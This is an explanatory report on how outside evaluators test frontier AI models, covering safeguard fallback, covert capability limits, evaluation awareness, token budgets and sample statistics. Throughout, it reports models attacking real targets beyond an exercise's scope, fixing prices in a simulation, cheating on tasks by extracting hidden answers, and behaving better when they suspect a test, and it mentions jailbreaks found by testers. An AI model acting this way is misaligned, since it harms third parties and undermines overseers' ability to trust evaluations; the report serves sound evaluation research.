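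Evaluators can therefore test a model without safeguards to learn about what it can do, and with them to learn about what the public can obtain. In July 2026, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the exercise ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Fable 5 has. The result is a warning for Glasswing partners, who use the model without those safeguards, but it doesn't show how often Fable 5 customers would see the same behaviour.

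### How fallback changes a score

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest case of one model in two configurations, since they have the same weights. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. For cybersecurity, a probe first checks the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

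What happens next depends on the product. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can opt in to fallback. Two outside evaluators who run the same test on the same day can therefore get different scores.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a test has 100 cybersecurity tasks and the classifiers flag 80 of them. The fallback model solves 30% of the tasks it gets, and the main model solves 70%. The measured score is

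0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 70% = 24% + 14% = 38%

Every flagged task would count as a failure under the API's default setting, so someone using it would correctly measure 14%, while a vetted partner with the safeguards off would correctly measure 70%.

The 38% score would be the same whether the main model could solve all 80 flagged tasks or none of them. An outsider therefore can't calculate the main model's ability from that score, even knowing the share of flagged tasks and the fallback model's score. The example also assumes that flagged tasks are no harder than the others, which is doubtful because classifiers are supposed to catch the more dangerous ones.

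Anthropic's published scores show how much the effect varies between tests:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 10.75 of 16 steps | Not reported | 5.56 of 16 steps |

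On SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld-Verified, safeguards made almost no difference to the scores. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. If those trials had matched Opus's average score and the rest had matched Mythos's, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. Its actual score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus may have performed worse when continuing half-finished work. Chance could also explain the gap, since the Mythos score is based on only 445 trials.

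On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such work and published no cybersecurity capability scores for Fable 5. The inference is reasonable, but the flag came after 27 turns on average. A user who gets that much help from the stronger model may end up somewhat ahead of one who starts with Opus.

Fallback also affects tests unrelated to safety. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. The cybersecurity classifiers block this task, so Anthropic published no separate score for Fable 5.

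When no request falls back, a result for Fable 5 also applies to Mythos 5. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending business against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only one of the three to start fixing prices with its rivals, after describing the practice as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". No request in the test triggered the fallback, so this behaviour came from the weights Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Evaluators who log every fallback can check their own results in the same way.

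### Why a low rate across sessions says little about a safety test

Anthropic reported at launch that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. That figure is an average over all users, whereas a safety test consists largely of requests that the classifiers are meant to detect. Anthropic found that over half of the conversations fell back to Opus in about 440 tests where an AI investigator tried to get Fable 5 to help with misuse.

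Both rates can be right. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 sessions, 400 concern cybersecurity or biology, and the classifiers flag 90% of those and none of the others. The overall rate is 3.6%, but an evaluator who tests only those subjects will see a rate of 90%.

In the misuse investigations, Fable 5 seemed less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8, even though Opus took over in more than half of the conversations. This is useful evidence about the public product, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from its classifiers.

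### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable 5's launch announcement described safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The 319-page system card described another, for requests about building frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, in which the safeguard covered work such as setting up the first and largest stage of a model's training, spreading that training over many machines, and designing AI chips.

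On these requests, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively and without the user knowing, instead of refusing or falling back. Anthropic named three methods: altering the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its behaviour, and fine-tuning a small set of extra weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it was doing this because it was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards.

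The reaction was hostile, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work this way. Critics seem to have objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even if they were frustrating.

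Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said it had wanted to launch quickly, and that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because it has to be robust to people probing it to find out what triggers it. A hidden safeguard, it said, can be narrower, with very few false alarms.

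Anthropic still restricts requests about frontier model development, but the apps now show when a flagged request falls back to Opus 4.8, and the API returns a reason when it blocks one. The system card's change log, dated 11 June, records that Anthropic replaced its description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about how the earlier version affected the model's alignment. The card still mentions that the original safeguard modified the model's capabilities while it was running, and that early, unlaunched prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning.

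A hidden safeguard of this kind gives outside evaluators false negatives that look like ordinary failures. Someone who asked Fable 5 to set up a training run in its first days might have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the best the model could do. Although the figure is only 0.03%, it includes tests of whether AI can speed up AI research. Other machine-learning results from those days are also in doubt, because nobody outside Anthropic could tell which requests the safeguard had affected. Evaluators can exclude the affected answers when the fallback is visible.

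Anthropic's argument about probing has some merit, and it applies to any safeguard that attackers can test by trial and error. But it is a better reason to hide the signal from users than from evaluators, who could have received a log of affected requests afterwards. An evaluator with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might have noticed a difference between them, but few people had both. The public learned of this safeguard because Anthropic described it in the system card. If a developer did not disclose a similar safeguard, outsiders would find it very hard to detect through queries alone.

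### Testing a model before it is finished

GPT-4 is the best-known early example of outsiders testing a version that the public never received. Before the model's launch in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help, and found the versions it tested ineffective at this. OpenAI's report acknowledged that the testers didn't have the final model, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better.

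Later training can also make a model worse. On a large multiple-choice exam, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence in its answers and how often it was right grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after OpenAI trained it to act as an assistant. An outsider who had tested only the early version would have wrongly told users that they could trust GPT-4's stated probabilities almost completely.

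Early testing is still worth doing because a developer can fix problems more easily before launch. The easiest way to check whether early findings apply to the released model is probably to rerun a few of the most important tests on the final version. If the results match the earlier ones, the rest of the early findings become more credible.

### Models that change or disappear

A model behind an API can change after outsiders have tested it. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling primes from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

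Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor looked at an earlier version of the same study, in which every number on the test was prime. They found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always "not prime", so neither was working out the answer. Much of the fall in programming scores came from formatting marks that the June model put around its code. The model's behaviour had changed a great deal, which was a problem for anyone whose software relied on it, but the tests were poor evidence that the model had lost ability.

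Developers now often let users choose a fixed, dated version of a model, which keeps the weights the same but not necessarily the classifiers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with deliberately broad safeguards and promised to narrow them. In the invented cybersecurity test above, if the classifiers flagged 40 tasks instead of 80, the score would rise from 38% to 54%, even though no model had changed.

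When a company retires a model, outsiders can no longer check earlier work that used it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, its family of programming models. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. After protests, OpenAI kept it available through its researcher programme. Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 had a similar effect for 19 days, because an outsider who had begun a test in the model's first three days could not finish it or have anyone else repeat it.

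GPT-2's weights are public, so anyone can still repeat a test from 2019 exactly. For a closed model, outside evaluators can record the version, date, settings and every fallback, and keep the full transcripts. Others can then check how the answers were scored, but they can't collect new answers.

### Private variants on public leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta announced that a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second there. That version was experimental and tuned for conversation. The version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when the leaderboard tested it.

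Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues showed that this was part of a wider practice. A few large companies could test many private variants on the leaderboard and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies' scores differed by 17 points.

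Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. If, for illustration, each score has a typical error of 10 points, the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be about 20 points above their true level on average. That advantage fades if the leaderboard keeps collecting votes on the winner. If the variants differ in quality, the high score may be accurate, but only for the variant that was tested. A leaderboard can prevent both problems by scoring only public versions and publishing every result.

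### The case for two sets of results

In 2025 Dillon Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued that companies should report safety tests run both before and after adding safeguards. They found that companies rarely tested both versions, and that published results were often too vague to guide policy.

Testing a model only with its safeguards, or only without them, leaves an important question open. As Fable 5's launch figures showed, a model can fail at hacking tasks only because its safeguards stop it. If that model's weights leaked, the result could be a disaster, whereas a leaked model that can't hack would do little harm. If a model without safeguards succeeds at the tasks, readers still don't know whether the public can get the same help. With both results, they can see how much depends on the safeguards, and so how much effort should go into testing them.

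One objection is that publishing detailed results from tests without safeguards helps criminals identify which models are worth attacking or stealing. Bowen and colleagues proposed requiring companies to give approved government bodies the results both with and without safeguards, and setting minimum standards for what companies tell the public. Cost is a smaller concern, since a company that has built a test can usually run it again with different settings.

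The Fable 5 system card states which configuration each test used and gives scores for both configurations on several programming tests. For cybersecurity, however, Anthropic measured ability only without safeguards and inferred the public version's performance from the flagging rate. Testing with fallback switched on would have shown whether those 27 turns of help from the stronger model matter.

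### Models that suspect a test

Even when an evaluator tests the same version the public uses, the results may not carry over if the model behaves differently during tests. Recent models are good at recognising tests, and they don't always mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations in UK AISI's testing but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. In the system card for Mythos 5, UK AISI reported that the model could tell real usage from imitated usage 84% of the time when asked to compare them. In a test that didn't raise the subject, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test.

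In work covered by UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That is much more often than Mythos 5 did, but the tests may have differed, so the two results don't measure a trend. The model may also have considered the possibility without believing it, and a model that suspects a test might still behave as usual.

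Evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test is limited but growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when an added sentence said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them "very tentative". Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming problem with a flaw it could exploit, which is consistent with it mainly avoiding obvious traps.

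In 200 scenarios, Anthropic suppressed patterns in Mythos 5's activations associated with being tested, and misbehaviour rose modestly. Only one of the three patterns gave a clear result, and suppressing unrelated patterns sometimes had effects of similar size, so part of the rise may have come simply from disturbing the model. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

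Suppose the 96% figure is accurate and an evaluator sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 tests (an invented result). If suspicion made no difference to the model's behaviour, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour was below about 0.3%. If suspicion might have prevented misbehaviour, only the 40 runs in which the model suspected nothing would show how it behaves when unsuspecting. From those runs, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 7%. Running more tests of the same kind would be an inefficient way to close that gap, because the model would be suspicious in 24 of every 25.

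How much this matters in real use depends on whether the model also suspects a test there. Anthropic points out that some situations are so strange that a model might suspect a test even when they are real. If it does, people would see the same behaviour that the model shows when it suspects a test during evaluation. Anthropic can't yet tell whether this happens, because it lacks real examples with comparably high stakes.

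In the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its hacking exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its claims about simulation therefore do little to excuse the attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

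## How time, token budgets and sample size limit a finding

A test that is too small can miss a dangerous ability, even when the evaluator has the right version of the model and the model does not recognize that it is being tested. Short or metered access limits a test in three ways. The number of days limits what the evaluator can build and check. The token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, can end an attempt before the model has finished. With fewer attempts, the test is more likely to miss rare successes or failures.

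Having plenty of time, tokens or samples is little help if one of the others is too limited. If a model needs 30 million tokens to complete a task and every attempt stops at 10 million, a hundred attempts will all fail.

### How many days evaluators get

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, UK AISI got an early snapshot on 22 September, a week before release. UK AISI and Apollo Research both sent summaries "on fairly short notice", and both called their findings preliminary.

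In a week of testing, Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception in 0% of cases, compared with up to 12% for the other models it tested. But the snapshot often recognised that it was being tested, and at least sometimes behaved more honestly when it did, so Apollo couldn't rule out that this explained part of the low rate. The week left that question open because settling it would have taken another round of experiments. Anthropic ran one itself, using the model's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested. Misbehaviour rose in some scenarios, though not above the level of the older Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.

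The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the public testing periods for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5, and METR disclosed its own for GPT-5. In the most extreme recent case, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

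| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Seven days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (biology tests) | Eight days |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | UK AISI (safeguard tests) | A "brief initial testing window" |
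| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AISI | None |

Only METR's four weeks with GPT-5 match the 20 business days described as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU's code of practice. The table includes only published access periods, so it can't show what is typical, but it shows no trend toward longer access.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build their own scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and keep notes) or re-run tests that went wrong. Evaluators then rely on existing tests, which work reasonably well for dangers that earlier models posed. A false negative is most likely for an ability that is new in this model, because nobody has written a test for it yet.

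A short testing period matters less when testers are trying to show that a weakness exists. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request of a given kind. The testers' skill also matters more than the hours they spend. Anthropic said that its bug bounty for Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, yet UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing period.

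OpenAI said it had fixed the problem in GPT-5.5, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But UK AISI couldn't properly test that configuration. Transformer concluded that the public has only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. That slightly overstates the problem, since outside testers were involved, but OpenAI ran the campaigns and reported the result. Developers often change their safeguards in the last days before launch because testers have found something, so reserving a few days to retest the final version would probably be more useful than spending them at the start.

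However, longer access can delay a release and tie up the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues also note that a model may change a good deal during those 20 days, in which case evaluators spend a month on a version the public never gets.

### Tokens per attempt

An agent on a long task repeatedly runs a command, reads the result, and decides what to do next. At each step it normally processes much of the earlier history again, so token use rises quickly even when the model writes little. If the budget runs out, the evaluator records a failure, the same result it would record for a model that could not work out how to proceed.

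Token budgets used to matter less, because most models soon got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. Then UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. About 8% of the institute's tasks went unsolved until it raised the cap from ten million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so there was no obvious point at which to stop, and each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

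The effect depends strongly on the subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave frontier models budgets far above the usual ones on seven sets of tasks. On five of these they measured the average gain over the typical published budget:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Expanded budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
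| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two programming tests are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets there. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so an academic with very little money can test medical advice about as well as a government institute can. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests this is because extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code, and help little when it gets no useful feedback.

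One could reasonably object that such generous tests overstate what models can do for real users. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted a task as solved if any was right. In half the attempts, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone asking a factual question usually can't tell which of several answers is right, so the lower figure is closer to the gain they would see, though still too high. The generous set-up seems fair for hacking, because an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked.

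A low token cap can distort comparisons between models. UK AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability, was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did. The fitted trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, so the lower cap, chosen to keep results comparable, had made progress look slower.

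The same work gives evaluators a rough planning guide. Agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week. Token use varies widely around this pattern, and the institute has checked it only for software and cybersecurity. Still, an evaluator with five million tokens per attempt should not treat a failure on a week-long task as evidence that the agent is incapable of it.

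### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is the clearest example of these limits. The institute began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute averaged results over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

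Such challenges test one skill at a time. A real attack needs dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. (The abstract of its paper on the simulation, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives 14 hours, so this figure is rough.)

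Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, doing so in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The token budget greatly affected the results. Opus 4.6 averaged only 9.8 steps with ten million tokens, and no model the institute tested has finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. An outsider with a cap of ten million would therefore have reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the attack, and repeating the test with the same cap wouldn't have corrected the mistake. Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the institute's result is a lower bound on what the model could do in that simulation.

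Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves attacking industrial equipment. The institute drew only limited conclusions from this because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the attempt barely tested its skill with the industrial equipment. A summary that said only that the model "failed the industrial attack" could lead readers to conclude, with little evidence, that it lacks that skill.

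Other features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. To find out, the institute needs a simulation with defenders, which it says it is building, rather than a larger token budget.

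In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. The institute said that notable jumps in ability don't always require a new model release.

### Whether six in ten is better than three in ten

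The newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often, but ten attempts are weak evidence of a large improvement. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested frontier agents on a separate set of simulated attacks, found that their results vary a lot from one run to the next.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

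(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share of successes, n the number of attempts, and z is 1.96. For three successes in ten this comes to

(0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384

or about 11% to 60%. For six in ten it is about 31% to 83%. The two ranges overlap heavily.

The two checkpoints had three and six successes, out of 20 attempts in total. By Fisher's exact test, if the checkpoints were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. That p-value is far above the 5% that researchers commonly require it to be below before they call a difference established.

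Given these results, someone who began with no opinion about either checkpoint should think it about 90% likely that the newer one is better. But the test was too small to settle the matter. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each checkpoint would give a significant result only about one time in eight. To raise that to four times in five, the institute would need around 45 attempts per checkpoint.

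Evaluators can also get more information from the same attempts. Counting the steps completed is more informative than recording a pass or fail, because it distinguishes an attempt that reaches step 30 from one that stops at step three. Each attempt is still only one observation, since a model that misses an early step may never reach the later ones. It also helps to check whether the average number of steps is still rising as the token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint's average levelled off within 100 million tokens, high but short of the full number of steps, while the older checkpoint's was still rising.

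The Cooling Tower results add some evidence. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts there and failed them all, the difference between three successes and none has a p-value of about 21%, which is again only suggestive.

Running both versions on many different tasks is probably the best approach, because it cancels out differences in difficulty and guards against one simulation happening to suit one version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined scores from several cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, and rated the version released to Glasswing partners in April much stronger than an early internal checkpoint. If UK AISI tested the same two versions, there is good evidence of a real improvement, mostly from the index.

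Confidence intervals cover only random sampling variation. When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR analysed the runs. More attempts would have narrowed the interval around each possible result, but METR still wouldn't have known which result to use.

### No failures in a thousand trials

Evaluators looking for misbehaviour often find none, and then have to say how much that proves. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is still 5%:

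(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an evaluator sees no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The real number may well be zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to distinguish these cases. Lowering the limit to one failure in ten million uses would take 30 million clean trials.

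Even this estimate assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent. Evaluators often violate independence without noticing. If the 1,000 trials consist of 50 prompts run 20 times each, the evaluator has learned a lot about those 50 prompts and much less about others. As many as 6% of prompts (3/50) could still cause failures.

Small samples can miss behaviour that isn't rare. In UK AISI's hacking exercise of July 2026, agents took unauthorised action in ten of 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the exercise five times with Mythos 5 would have had a 31% chance of seeing no unauthorised action. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 13 runs.

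### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for a way to learn more from a small test. They reasoned that a request a model refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer on each further try, which they call the elicitation probability. A test that records only "refused" doesn't distinguish a request that succeeds once in 10,000 tries from one that succeeds once in a trillion, although the first is much more worrying.

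*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample, meaning the chance that its riskiest request draws a harmful answer, rises regularly with sample size. With each tenfold increase in requests, the logarithm of that probability shrinks in size by about the same factor. In an invented example, the riskiest request in a typical hundred draws a harmful answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in a thousand does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 requests has a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. An evaluator who had tested a thousand requests and seen no harmful answer would still have good reason to expect one soon after launch.

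The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the sample, after transforming them so that they should follow a straight line. Jones and colleagues tried it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest single request were that close. Their forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

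A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three gives only an upper limit, which for most clean tests is far above the true rate. It is harder to know whether the forecasting method works outside the laboratory, because it assumes that people will send the same kinds of request after launch as evaluators did before, and attackers change their approach when something fails. Each line is based on only ten scores, so one unusual request can shift the forecast. The longest forecasts went up to about 1,000 times the sample size, but going from 1,000 tests to ten million uses means forecasting to 10,000 times the sample size.

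It also needs precise probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly read these from the model's output probabilities, which few outsiders can see. When they estimated them by sampling instead, they needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, or at least a million in total.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers draw their sample of requests from small beta tests or earlier use, and a limited preview could supply one. This is one of the better arguments for releasing a model to a small group first, though it works poorly if the group consists of vetted security firms, whose requests differ from the public's. Outside evaluators have no such sample unless the developer shares one.

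For even rarer events, researchers have to look inside the model. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method breaks an unlikely event into a chain of likelier ones, much as a one-in-a-billion event can be nine one-in-ten events in a row. It searches the model's activations for states that get partway to the target, then restarts from them. So far they have tried it only on very small models with one to four layers, where the rare event was the model choosing a particular token. This is far from estimating how often a frontier model would help with a weapon, and an evaluator with black-box access couldn't use the method because it requires the model's activations.

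### What ten long attempts cost

At Fable 5's launch prices ($10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens), an attempt that used 100 million tokens would cost

100 × $10 = $1,000

if all of them were input, and

100 × $50 = $5,000

if all were output. Ten attempts would cost between $10,000 and $50,000 before any discounts. Comparing two versions properly, with about 45 attempts each, would cost between $90,000 and $450,000.

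Real bills are usually much lower. UK AISI reported that its runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At list prices like Fable 5's, a run that used the whole budget would cost at least $500. UK AISI was testing earlier models, and many runs presumably ended well before the cap. Developers also tend to charge less for text that the model has already processed, which makes up most of a long attempt. In a hypothetical attempt of 100 million tokens, 97 million might be repeated input at a tenth of the normal price, two million new input and one million output. The attempt would then cost $97 + $20 + $50 = $167, and ten would cost under $1,700.

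A government institute or a large company can pay even the undiscounted price without much difficulty, and METR gets many of its tokens free. A university group could probably afford ten attempts once, for a project with its own grant, but not for every new model. A PhD student with $1,000 of research credits from OpenAI or Anthropic could buy one attempt at the low end of the undiscounted range or a fifth of one at the high end, though good discounts might stretch the credits to six. Running the institute's whole suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts each, takes 355 runs. Those would cost about $3,600 at its reported average per run, or at least $177,500 if every run used 50 million tokens at Fable 5's undiscounted rates.

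Evaluators should probably set their budgets by what an attacker would be willing to spend. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With three successes in ten attempts, the undiscounted cost per success for The Last Ones would be about $3,300 to $16,700. A criminal group that expected a large ransom could easily afford that, so evaluators would learn little about the danger such a group poses from a test capped at a few dollars per attempt. As prices fall, people with less money will be able to afford it too.

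A member of the public could not have run this test even with enough money, because Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked most of the work or passed it to Opus 4.8.

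## What outside evaluators are told and what they may publish

Even with enough time and tokens, evaluators often can't interpret their results without information that only the developer has. When developers share that information, they usually set conditions on what the evaluator may publish. METR's work since 2025 is the best evidence on what developers share and the conditions they set, because METR has worked under several sets of terms and describes them publicly.

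### What a developer can tell an evaluator

Access to a model lets an evaluator run tests. Information about the model helps them decide which tests to run and what the results mean. Charnock and colleagues list four main kinds:

- Information about training data can show whether the model saw the test questions during training, in which case a high score may only reflect memory.
- Deployment settings include the system prompt and the tools the model can use. An evaluator who doesn't know them may test a set-up that nobody uses.
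- Internal test results show what the developer has already tried, so the evaluator can look for gaps or for results that disagree with their own.
- Details of safeguards help an evaluator distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by a classifier, and suggest where to look for weaknesses.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the meaning of a score can depend on such information. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours. A reader who knew only that number would think the model no better than Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had put at about 12 hours four months earlier. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than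 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

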